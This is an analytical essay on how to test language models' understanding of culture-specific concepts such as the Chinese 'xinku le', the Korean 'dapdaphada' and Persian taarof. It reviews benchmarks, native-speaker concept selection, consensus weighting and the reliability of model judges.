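In one sample item, a conversation turns to a festival of the Tao people, and the listener keeps pausing. The model has to recognise that the pauses signal an unstated gap in cultural knowledge. In another, the model is given an expression in Taiwanese Hokkien and five situations, and has to decide where the expression belongs. In a third, it has to reason across the older and newer senses of *qing*.

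The Hokkien item is an application test, and a dictionary gloss would help with it only if the wrong situations were easy to rule out. If all four wrong situations were close to the right one, a model would need to know when people say the expression. Hsieh and Lian have published no BETEL results so far.

In one proposed measure for questions of this sort, native speakers and a model choose the best of three continuations. The score is the model's rate of disagreement with the speakers' most common choice, minus the speakers' own rate. If the model disagrees on 40 per cent of items and the speakers' rate is 25 per cent, the score is 0.15. Subtracting the speakers' rate avoids penalising the model for questions on which the speakers themselves are divided.

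### More data, or a different encoder

The sceptic's objection about scarce data applies here too. Hsieh and Lian concede that their evidence does not settle this, and their scheme classes some failures as ones that better data would probably fix. They suggest a sharper test, which is to compare how well models translate informal and formal sentences between English and Mandarin. Informal text is abundant online in both languages, so if models translate the informal sentences worse, a general shortage of text can't be the reason. This would help, but translated informal text could still be scarce, since people translate contracts and news more often than chat.

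The objection is easier to assess if we separate whether English has an equivalent of *xinku le* from whether a model can learn to use the phrase. No amount of data will give English a phrase that people use exactly as Chinese speakers use *xinku le*, because that depends on English speakers. But more Chinese text could well teach a model when to say it. Bilingual people routinely use the phrase correctly without being able to find one English equivalent. A term can therefore be unalignable even for a model that has fully mastered it.

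The choice of encoder matters for a similar reason. An encoder that merges *xinku le* with "good job" would produce two similar clouds, and the pair would count as alignable. Only an encoder that has learned the Chinese distinctions could reveal a mismatch. Methods for detecting lexical gaps from word vectors have the same weakness.

Hsieh and Lian accept that two encoders can disagree and regard this as a strength, since they aim to diagnose a particular encoder. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but it is hard to reconcile with their thesis that unalignability is a structural property of certain concepts. To support that thesis, they would need to show that many encoders agree and that the clouds match native speakers' judgments about which uses of a term are alike.

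### Too many translations, or a universal vocabulary

Hsieh and Lian place their view between those of Quine and Wierzbicka. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and they agree when the linguist points at another rabbit and repeats the word. "Rabbit" seems the more natural translation, but "undetached rabbit parts" fits the same behaviour, since one is present whenever the other is. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist must first decide how to translate "same", and a different choice there would make "undetached rabbit parts" fit the answers too. George explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that, according to Quine's doctrine, if one way of understanding a foreign language is correct, many others are equally correct, and no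 fact decides between them.

Quine's problem is that many translations fit everything speakers are disposed to say. Hsieh and Lian's problem, that no translation fits, is more pressing for a tester. If a model agreed with Chinese speakers about every possible occasion for *xinku le*, Quine could still deny that there was a single right account of what the model meant by the phrase. But he could say the same of the Chinese speakers, and the model would still say the right thing to the courier.

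The linguist Anna Wierzbicka is far more hopeful about translation. Her Natural Semantic Metalanguage is a set of simple meanings, called semantic primes, that most or perhaps all languages have words or expressions for, according to NSM Approach's *NSM in a nutshell*. Its users currently propose 65 primes, and a chart from Griffith University (2011) includes KNOW, WANT, THINK, NOT and BECAUSE. They hold that anyone can spell out the meaning of any word, however local, in primes, and they call the result an explication. *Japanese key words and core cultural values* (Wierzbicka, 1991) applies the method to six concepts that many people consider peculiar to Japan, including *amae*, roughly a comfortable reliance on another person's indulgence.

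A shorter example is *kawaii*, which English speakers usually translate as "cute". *Browsing results for Japonic*, a bibliography from NSM Approach, summarises an explication by Yuko Asano-Cavanagh (2014) that begins "when people see this thing, they can't not feel something very good". That line alone would also fit a fine sunset. The explication then compares the feeling with another that people often cannot help having, and this comparison has to exclude the sunset.

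*Xinku le* could have an explication too. Here is an invented one:

> you did many things for some time
> you felt something bad because of this
> something good can happen to other people because you did these things
> I know this
> I feel something good towards you because of this

This explication fits the late-working team and the courier. It also explains the ironic use, since the sleeping brother has done nothing of the kind. But it excludes someone worn out by a hobby that benefits nobody else, and only Chinese speakers can say whether that is right. Linguists who use the method test a draft by substituting it for the word in real examples, and a single explication can take them weeks or months.

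If the explication passed such checks, it would explain in English when Chinese speakers say *xinku le*, but at five lines it would be too long to say to a courier at the door. So Wierzbicka could be right that English can express the meaning, and Hsieh and Lian could also be right that no English phrase has the same pattern of use. A thesis listed in NSM Approach's *Browsing results for Chinese* offers some support for Wierzbicka's view from a difficult case, the particles that Cantonese speakers put at the end of sentences to convey attitude, often several in a row. According to the thesis, combining its explications of single particles gives the meaning of the clusters.

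### Language models as writers of explications

A model that could write a sound explication of an unfamiliar word would be doing more than copying a dictionary. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, called DeepNSM, to write explications of a word from a few sentences containing it. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote over 440,000 candidate explications of English words, and the researchers kept about 44,000 that scored well on their automatic tests as training examples.

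On one test, an explication scores higher if it uses primes. Another measures how much the explication helps other models guess the word when it is hidden in a short passage, with adjustments for padding and missing information. On 149 English words, the larger DeepNSM model had a combined score of 24.6 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-4o at 22.9. Ordinary dictionary definitions scored 13.4.

The dictionary lost to DeepNSM only because its definitions use few primes. On the guessing test it scored higher, 12.1 against 7.3. Baartmans and colleagues call this result misleading because some definitions contain the word they define. Ten per cent do, but even if all of those had earned the maximum of 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, still above DeepNSM's score.

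The researchers also used Google Translate to put the explications into five languages with little online text and back into English. The explications changed less than dictionary definitions did. In Kinyarwanda, for example, explications from the larger DeepNSM model had a BLEU score of 55.6, compared with 35.1 for dictionary definitions. This is good evidence that simple words are easier to translate, but a wrong explication in simple words would also translate well. Baartmans and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's explication of "rough" read more like one of "pointy".

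Every test word was English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could write an explication of *xinku le* or dapdaphada. Baartmans and colleagues advise people to check any explication a model writes before relying on it. For culture-specific words, that check would have to include new situations, so the explication would need testing like any other definition.

### What translation benchmarks measure

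*Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts translation difficulties into thirteen types, including puns, verb forms that show politeness, religious references and words for things other cultures don't single out. Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal, belongs to the last type. The paper also lists six ways of handling these difficulties, such as borrowing the foreign word or replacing a joke with a different one.

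The researchers used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences of each type in Spanish and in Japanese, then to translate each one into English seven times, once with each translation strategy and once without instructions. This produced 18,200 translations. Bilingual readers ranked samples of them and, on average, preferred translations with an added explanation, such as a note on what *sobremesa* means. The preference was stronger when they imagined reading a textbook and weaker when they imagined watching a film.

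These rankings measure what readers like. The readers already knew both languages, so their choices don't show whether the gloss would help someone who had never heard of *sobremesa*. The choices also show little about whether the model grasps the concept, because the readers' favourite method is to add a gloss, and glosses are what models can most easily copy.

*From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CulT-Eval, which tests translation accuracy. It has 7,959 Chinese sentences with English reference translations, each containing an idiom, custom, institution or other culturally loaded term. Annotators marked the term and explained it in one sentence. The researchers sort errors into seven types, two of which describe what happens to *xinku le*. In "neutralization", the translation makes the term generic, and in "pragmatic shift", it changes the politeness or the relationship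 between the speakers.

Han and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments of whether each translation conveyed the marked term. The correlation was 0.30 for BLEU and 0.45 for COMET, a trained scoring model. Their own method, which has a language model check the translation against the annotators' explanation of the term, reached 0.68. In a further test on one model's translations, removing the explanation cut the correlation from 0.88 to 0.62, so the grading model evidently needed the explanation to judge many of the terms.

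The benchmark covers much more than untranslatable terms, including the Chinese for a standing-room-only ticket, which English can name. Some reference translations are also weaker than a good model's output. For an idiom about realising one has gone astray and turning back, the reference reads that a man "retracted from the wrong path". A model that wrote "saw the error of his ways" would share few words with it. Human judges don't provide a fixed standard either. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), which uses the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, found that judgments varied with the evaluators' expertise and the culture they grew up in.

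### Why a good translation is weak evidence

A model could correctly translate *xinku le* as "good job" from the manager and "thanks" from the customer even if all it has learned about the phrase is that it is a kind thing to say about work. The customer's scene includes a parcel and a doorstep, so the model can choose "thanks" based on what English speakers usually say when a parcel arrives. The better a model's English, the more of the translation it can get right from the setting alone.

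A translation item also doesn't test the hardest decision, which is whether a phrase suits the occasion. A Chinese speaker has already made that decision by putting *xinku le* in the sentence, so the model has no chance to use it where no Chinese speaker would. Similarly, a translator can usually render *dapdaphada* in a Korean novel acceptably as "frustrated", even if she would wrongly have used the Korean word about the savings offer that closed an hour ago.

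A model translating an English film script into Chinese would have to decide for itself whether to use *xinku le* when a woman thanks a courier. But a plain Chinese "thank you" would also be correct there, so omitting the phrase wouldn't show that the model fails to understand it. A tester learns more by describing the scene and asking whether a Chinese speaker could say *xinku le*, then changing one detail, such as who did the work or who benefited, and asking again.

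## How native speakers choose the concepts and judge the answers

A test can include *xinku le* only if somebody thinks of it. Many multilingual tests start from a list of questions in English. For example, *CULEMO* (2025), a test of emotions across cultures, asks how people feel when various events happen to them. The researchers collected the events in English and used Google Translate to translate them into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish. Native speakers then approved the translations, fixing problems such as gender references in Amharic, but the list of events was already complete.

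A translated test could include dapdaphada, but only if the person writing the English already knew the Korean concept. Otherwise, a translator might choose dapdaphada for "frustrating", but the answer key would still be about frustration. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, use the phrase "unknown unknowns" for things that matter in a culture but that outside researchers don't know to look for. Outsiders also ask about customs that a culture doesn't have. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found that an earlier benchmark included a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

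Any language that supplies the list has this advantage. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) tested how well multilingual word databases could represent 32 concepts across nine languages. A database built around English meanings could express 68 per cent of the correct links for English, but only 49 to 51 per cent for the Asian languages. One built around Hindi could express 75 to 76 per cent for Indian languages and 59 to 68 per cent for the others.

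### Five speakers and eighteen fields

In native-speaker-led selection, speakers of a language propose and rank the concepts used in a test. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) used this method to build MaRVL, a test based on photographs, which they describe in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*. Most photograph-based tests at the time drew on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs labelled with nouns from the English database WordNet. Its best-known subset has 1,000 labels, 147 of which are kinds of dog.

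They built MaRVL in six steps:

1. The researchers chose Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.
2. They took 18 semantic fields, such as birds, clothing, sport and celebrations, from a dictionary project that compares vocabulary across the world's languages.
3. Five native speakers of each language proposed 5 to 10 concepts from their culture for each field, usually by sending a link to a Wikipedia page. The researchers paid ten pence a link.
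4. Each proposal counted as a vote. The researchers kept the top five concepts in each field, or more if there was a tie, as long as at least two people had proposed them.
5. Native speakers looked for twelve photographs of each concept, and the researchers dropped any concept with fewer than eight usable ones.
6. Professional translators wrote statements about pairs of photographs, each one true of two pairs and false of two others. Other speakers then labelled the pairs without seeing the answers.

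The vote produced 86 to 96 concepts per language. Of these, 72.4 per cent had votes from at least three of the five speakers, and the rest had two. WordNet had no entry for 21.1 per cent of the concepts. The share ranged from 8.0 per cent for Swahili to 30.2 per cent for Tamil. The missing concepts include Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard.

Liu and colleagues take the votes as a sign of high consensus. Some agreement was inevitable, because the percentage covers only the winning concepts, and five people who each list up to ten fruits are bound to name some of the same ones. Still, a concept that three out of five people name independently is probably familiar to many speakers.

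The 21.1 per cent doesn't measure how many of the concepts English speakers lack. WordNet has no entry for the dosa, but many restaurants in English-speaking countries serve dosas under that name. Most of the other concepts, such as basketball, avocados and drums, are familiar almost everywhere. MaRVL's concepts have Wikipedia pages in more languages than ImageNet's do. When people name things that are common in their own lives, they often name things that are common elsewhere too.

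### Concepts that nobody can photograph

Liu and colleagues asked for concepts that were common or representative among speakers and, ideally, "physical and concrete". They repeated the request for common concepts to keep out unusual items of heritage and folklore. The preference for physical concepts made sense for a test with photographs, but it excludes most interpretive concepts. None of the 18 fields covers feelings, family relations or manners, so a Korean speaker who proposed dapdaphada would have had no field to put it in.

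The list includes celebrations and religion, but the test covers only what a camera can record. One Tamil concept is *jallikattu*, a festival event in which people try to tame a bull. One statement about it is that more than two players in yellow shirts are taming the bull in one of the photographs. A model can check this by finding the bull and counting shirts, without knowing what the event means to the people there.

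For feelings and courtesies, nearly every step would have to change. The right-hand column below is one way to do it.

| Step | MaRVL | A version for feelings and courtesies |
|---|---|---|
| What speakers propose | Common things in a field such as fruit | Words, each with an occasion when they would use it |
| Evidence that others share the concept | Usually a Wikipedia page, then votes | Examples from several speakers who have not conferred |
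| What they vote on | Which concepts to keep | Which concepts to keep, then which scenes each one fits |
| Material | Photographs | Short scenes that speakers write in their own language |
| Test item | A statement true of two pairs and false of two | A word that fits two scenes and not two similar ones |

The last step needs the least change, and it would produce near misses. A Korean speaker might write two scenes that show dapdaphada and two that only resemble it, including one about the savings offer that closed an hour ago. Other Koreans would then sort the scenes without seeing the writer's labels. If they all rejected the savings scene, it would be a near miss. If they disagreed, it would be a borderline case, and the tester shouldn't penalise a model for either answer.

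*ScopeBench* (2026) asked native residents of 49 countries to describe behaviour that is acceptable or unacceptable in their culture but that outsiders might not know about. This can capture courtesies that no photograph would show. However, people must guess what outsiders don't know, which probably favours striking customs over everyday ones. Many Koreans might not think to mention dapdaphada, for example, because the word is so ordinary.

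In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants see a list of values that might bear on a question, choose the relevant ones, add any that are missing and rank them by importance. Adding values lets participants raise ideas the researchers hadn't thought of, although a ready-made list still influences what people say.

Uzor and colleagues built CAB-Igbo, a set of 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. They drew the questions from community sources, and native speakers checked every one. The topics include kinship, etiquette and proverbs, and one question is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Each question has four possible answers, and some of the wrong ones reflect particular misunderstandings. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong answer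 is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism".

That answer reflects a Western assumption, but its wording makes it easy to rule out. This may help explain why Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 99.0 per cent of the time in English. A better near miss would describe something an Igbo family might do. The expert-written concept cards in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) could help, because they record the boundary conditions of each concept.

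### MaRVL's scores, then and now

In 2021 the best multilingual model averaged 56.1 per cent on MaRVL, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 96 per cent for people. Song, Khanuja and Neubig (2024) found in *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* that GPT-4V averaged 82.1 per cent, about the same as its 81.4 per cent on a similar English test. GPT-4V is several generations old, so current models would probably score higher. *VLURes* (2025) also reports a large improvement on 78 of MaRVL's Swahili examples, but it used different tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable.

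Translating the statements into English raised the scores of the 2021 models but lowered GPT-4V's average to 76.1 per cent. In one Chinese statement about apples, for example, a colour word for green with a little cyan became "turquoise". GPT-4V judged the original statement correctly but the translation incorrectly.

### Letting a community set the goals

The speakers who worked on MaRVL chose the concepts, but the researchers had already chosen the fields, the task and the purpose. Bella and colleagues object that language technology projects usually give native speakers subordinate roles, such as labelling or checking data, if they involve them at all. In their alternative, the LiveLanguage initiative, a local institution such as a university or language centre first decides why the community wants a language resource. It then chooses the languages and topics, then the people, and finally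 the tools.

LiveLanguage provides software and advice. The local institution builds the resource, keeps the intellectual property and decides whether to add the results to a shared database, the Universal Knowledge Core. Bella and colleagues give the example of a project to teach children minority languages of the Italian Alps, such as Ladin and Cimbrian. It would need teachers, students and enthusiasts, and would start with basic vocabulary. A project to preserve local culture might start with words for food.

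The shared database can record that a language has no word for a concept. It can also store a local concept, such as the Japanese concept of raw brown rice, under its own language without adding it to the common list of concepts. But Bella and colleagues acknowledge that the common list began with WordNet and still reflects an English-speaking view of the world.

This approach gives speakers far more control than MaRVL did. It is unclear whether it would also produce better test items, because LiveLanguage builds vocabularies and its creators have not compared the two methods. A community that wants to teach its children basic words may not want to test chatbots on courtesies. If the local institution promotes a standard form of the language, other forms could still go unrecorded.

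### Who counts as a native speaker

*JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural mistakes in chatbot answers, relied on 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each had to have lived in the country for at least half their life and be proficient in both its language and English. The residency rule would exclude a 51-year-old who left Korea at 25 but accept a 20-year-old who moved there at nine. The English requirement may matter more, because it excludes Koreans who speak only Korean, whose use of *dapdaphada* is the least likely to have shifted towards "frustrating". The researchers also recruited largely through universities, and they warn that younger, more educated people may notice different mistakes.

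Someone who left Turkey twenty years ago may speak Turkish perfectly well but have a different idea of what is common there than people who stayed. Liu and colleagues hired some of their annotators through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and those workers lived mostly in North America and Western Europe. A tester could include speakers who live abroad and record where they live, so that anyone can check whether their answers differ.

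Dialects raise similar problems. Uzor and colleagues included Imo State, whose speech is the reference point for standard Igbo, and Ebonyi State, whose dialect is much rarer online. When they told models to answer as someone from one state or the other, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They take this to mean that the models treat the state names as empty labels. But the right answers were the same for both states, so accuracy could not reveal whether a model knew the differences between them.

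AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They criticise the field for treating countries as cultures and individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture.

### What a vote does to minority uses

With five speakers and a minimum of two votes, a minority concept is unlikely to be selected. If the five speakers are a random sample, a word that one speaker in ten would propose has about an 8 per cent chance of getting at least two votes, compared with 81 per cent for a word that half of all speakers would propose. A word with enough votes must also make the top five. The selection could easily leave out a courtesy that only older people or one region use, although some of a chatbot's users will expect it.

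Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, replaces equal votes with weighted ones. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, explain the method and apply it to language models. It starts with how closely each pair of people agree across many questions. It then finds the one pattern that accounts for as much of that agreement as possible, and gives each person a "competence" score for how well they fit it. The consensus answer to question m is

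ỹₘ = Σₙ cₙRₙₘ / Σₙ cₙ

where Rₙₘ is person n's answer and cₙ is that person's competence.

Suppose three Koreans score how well dapdaphada fits the lapsed savings offer as 2, 3 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If their competence scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, the consensus is (2 + 2.7 + 2.7) / 2.2, or about 3.4. The plain average would be 4.7.

The third person may have been careless, in which case the lower weight is useful. But she may instead belong to a group that uses the word more broadly, and then the method gives her answers less weight because she is in a minority. If the main pattern explains little of the agreement, or a second pattern is nearly as strong, the speakers may not share a single standard. A tester could then look for separate groups and write an answer key for each.

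### Disagreement among speakers

Most projects remove disagreement from the data. Uzor and colleagues changed or dropped questions that speakers could not agree on, and JuICE includes a mistake only if every native speaker who checked it agreed it was one. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it can hide where a concept's boundary is unclear. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record ambiguity and disagreement and to allow more than one correct answer.

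For dapdaphada, this could mean publishing the votes on each scene. If nine Koreans out of ten reject the lapsed offer, a model that accepts it has probably made a mistake. If five accept it, speakers disagree about whether the word applies, and a model that always gives a confident yes or no has missed that disagreement. It would help to ask people both whether they would use the word themselves and whether they think most Koreans would. The answers can differ, just as someone who dislikes a courtesy can still know exactly when others expect it. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* makes the same distinction by asking participants for their own values and, separately, for what their community expects.

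Raters can broadly agree and still get a low score on an agreement statistic. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their cultures. Agreement was 0.81 among the Hausa raters but only 0.33 among the Xichangana raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the Xichangana raters broadly agreed that the stories were culturally inadequate. They gave nearly all of them low scores and differed only in the details, so there was little variation for the statistic to measure.

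People in different countries can also use the same rating scale differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A 6 from a Korean speaker and a 6 from an American may therefore not reflect the same judgment. Asking a yes-or-no question about whether a word fits a scene avoids part of this problem.

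### Reference answers and the case against them

Sorting questions are easy to mark against speakers' votes, but advice is harder because there are many good replies to someone who feels dapdaphada. Usually, a speaker writes a reference answer and the marker compares the model's reply with it. Oh and colleagues argue that fixed references and simple accuracy scores penalise different but culturally valid replies. They also want researchers to examine every choice in a test's design for cultural assumptions, even when the task seems neutral. In Korea, for instance, emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather, which a marker who values getting straight to the point might treat as padding.

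Their argument is strong for advice and emails but weaker for sorting. If all the Korean speakers say that the father who won't read out his screen makes his daughter feel dapdaphada, an answer key with one right answer is fine. It also becomes hard to tell whether a model serves Koreans as well as it serves Americans if every community sets its own tasks and standards. Oh and colleagues agree that equal performance across languages matters, but their position paper has no experiments and does not show how to combine that aim with community-set standards.

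A list of criteria is more flexible than a reference answer. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, a 2026 paper, involves community members in writing the criteria. To do this remotely, it suggests the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For dapdaphada, one criterion might be that the reply reflects that something is still in the way.

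### When a model does the marking

Marking thousands of open answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. But the judge may share the first model's misunderstanding and mark its wrong answers as correct, as a model can when it checks its own examples.

Uzor and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. A native-speaker linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the same 1,238 answers to questions about Igbo culture. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.833 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, which the model marked much more generously. When Gemini answered the same questions itself, the linguist rated only 26 per cent of its explanations fully correct, so it was often marking answers to questions that it could not answer itself.

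This evidence is weak because only one human, a linguist, marked the answers. The linguist gave each answer identical scores for accuracy and richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but an accurate one can certainly be thin. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from one strict or unusual marker.

JuICE provides better evidence, with more speakers and newer models. Native speakers and two models marked mistakes in 1,050 chatbot responses, and native speakers then checked the marked passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge tested, found 55 per cent of the confirmed mistakes, and 46 per cent of the passages it flagged were confirmed mistakes. Some of its other flags may also have been right, since the researchers don't claim their list is complete. No judge found more than 48 per cent of the mistakes that people had spotted themselves.

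The judges were worst at finding the mistakes that matter most for interpretive concepts. The six strongest found 38 to 69 per cent of factual errors about a culture but only 19 to 31 per cent of cases where essential cultural context was missing. They were also poor at spotting wrong connotations, such as when a story uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each type of mistake raised the share it found only slightly, from 34 to 39 per cent.

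Other studies are more encouraging. In *CURE* (2025), a model judge agreed with three trained annotators about which answers were correct almost as well (0.79) as the annotators agreed with one another (0.82). So a model can apply a rubric much as trained people do. But *Jury Duty* (2026) points out that agreement with human markers doesn't show whose judgments a model matches. Learning a rubric is also different from growing up with a concept, so a model judge could match trained markers closely and still disagree with Korean speakers about dapdaphada.

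Model judges don't always err in the same direction, so testers can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount. In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts to Indian culture, the model judges scored more generously than people did. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers language lessons in ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. Agreement with human raters also varies between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of the Hausa raters, but no model judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with those of the AmaXhosa raters.

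Adding more model judges may not help, because several models can agree on an answer that the community would reject. Pothugunta and Lalor compared ten models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. On economic values, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on only about 30 per cent of questions, yet the models agreed with one another more than people did. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' agreement, because half of them came from the Qwen family and each answered six times under different prompts.

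Oh and colleagues call this problem "epistemic circularity". Testers can reduce it by using sorting questions, which need no judge. When a question needs an open answer, they can give the judge the native speakers' verdicts and reasons. They then need to test the judge on answers about near misses that speakers of that language have already marked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to distinguish failures of linguistic competence from failures of cultural competence. For example, a judge that can spot bad Korean grammar might still accept the lapsed savings offer as a case of dapdaphada.

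## Tests that put a concept to work in new social situations

Once speakers have agreed where a concept applies, a tester can give a model a situation that calls for the concept and see how it responds. The best-developed test of this kind concerns taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean, refuse things they want and play down compliments. *TARAZ* (2026), a benchmark of Persian cultural questions, cites taarof as a concept with no clear English equivalent.

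Suppose a taxi driver in Iran says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. The visitor couldn't work out from the definition "ritual politeness" whether this driver wants his fare, and a model that has learned only that definition could easily make the same mistake.

### Building a scenario

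*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 450 short role-plays. Each one specifies a place, a role for the user, a role for the model, sometimes a little background, and the user's opening line. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office and the user plays the boss, who gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The researchers also recorded the kind of reply Persian etiquette requires, but didn't show it to the model. Here the employee should decline at first.

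The prompt sets the scene in Iran and asks for the next line of the conversation without mentioning taarof, so the model has to recognize that the practice applies, as it would with a real user. The instructions for writing scenarios in *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of longer conversations set in East and Southeast Asia, similarly ban phrases such as "save face" and "show respect", so that a model has to infer the custom from the way people talk.

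Sadr and colleagues took 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote scenarios for them. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario, and five native speakers reviewed all 450. (The paper gives the number of original scenarios as 100 in one place and 150 in another, but only 150 is consistent with that total.) Depending on the scenario, the model being tested has to begin the ritual, recognise a formulaic offer, or answer one courtesy with another.

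In about 30 per cent of the scenarios, taarof would be a mistake. In one, an employee brings a traditional tea from her culture to a meeting and asks the CEO to try some. Declining could seem disrespectful, so the CEO should accept. In another, a cooking instructor who is unsure about a new recipe asks a student to taste the cake and comment on it, and a polite refusal would look unhelpful. These scenarios resemble ones that call for taarof, and a model that had learned only to refuse things would fail them.

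GPT-4 marked each reply yes or no, based on the scenario and the researchers' description of what etiquette requires. The researchers also marked 50 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 47 of them (94 per cent). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent, but the main differences in the results are much larger than this uncertainty.

### Models answer like people who don't know the practice

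The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from family while living elsewhere, and 11 non-Iranians. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed Persian etiquette.

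| Who replied | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios that call for directness |
|---|---|---|
| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |

The models' high scores in the last column are weak evidence of skill, because someone who had never heard of taarof would usually accept the tea and taste the cake. The non-Iranians also did well on these scenarios. The models replied much like people who take every offer at face value.

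Native speakers matched the answer key in 81.8 per cent of the taarof scenarios. The key came from published descriptions of taarof rather than a vote, so some of their other replies may be reasonable disagreements with it. Their score is therefore a fairer standard for a model than 100 per cent. Sadr and colleagues didn't ask the models to define taarof first, so the results don't show how often a model that can define taarof fails to apply it (the potemkin rate).

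Sadr and colleagues' overall scores are less trustworthy than their separate scores for scenarios that do and don't call for taarof. They report that DeepSeek V3 got 56.2 per cent of all the scenarios right. But it scored 36.6 per cent on the 70 per cent of scenarios that call for taarof, so even a perfect score on the rest would have brought its total to only 55.6 per cent. Llama 3's overall score of 54.8 per cent matches its score on only the scenarios later used for training. Based on the percentages in the training tables, Llama 3 got 234 of 448 replies right, or 52.2 per cent. In the same tables, it scored 38.8 per cent on the taarof scenarios, about three points below its main result, so small differences between the models may mean nothing.

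Translating the taarof scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, GPT-4o's by 33.1 points and Claude's by 25.2. Llama 3 and Dorna gained less, at 12.8 and 11.0 points. The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English replies showed, though gains from a native-language prompt can have several causes. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points but made little difference to the larger models, which suggests that these were replying much as they would have for any country.

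### Polite but wrong, and right for the wrong reason

General politeness doesn't explain success at taarof. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, which classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent were appropriate under taarof. For instance, when a colleague offered to share some lunch, Llama 3 thanked him, said it would love to try some and asked what he had. This reply would get full marks on a politeness test based on English manners, but it was inappropriate under taarof.

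Other replies did what taarof requires, but for unrelated reasons. GPT-4o declined a female colleague's lunch, saying that men and women in Iran shouldn't share food. Claude insisted that a woman take the last seat on a bus because "ladies should be offered a seat". Neither prompt had given the model a gender.

To measure the effect of gender, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the other person's gender. GPT-4o followed etiquette in 43.6 per cent of replies to women and 30.9 per cent of replies to men. The figures for Claude were 46.4 and 32.7 per cent. Some research suggests that Iranians do use more taarof with women, but the courtesies in these scenarios were due to both men and women. Part of the models' modest success therefore seems to come from a rule about gallantry that happens to give the right answer when the other person is a woman. A judge that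 checks only whether the reply fits the key can't distinguish this rule from an understanding of taarof. Some of the non-Iranian participants used the same rule, explaining that a gentleman doesn't let a woman pay.

### Has training taught taarof or a habit of refusing?

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, with 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing. They kept all variations of a scenario in the same set, so that the model would not train on a near copy of a test item. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of appropriate replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of replies to the same scenario, which made the appropriate reply more likely and the inappropriate one less likely. The numbers of correct replies below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

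| Version of Llama 3 | Taarof scenarios (78) | Directness scenarios (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) |
| After DPO | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) |

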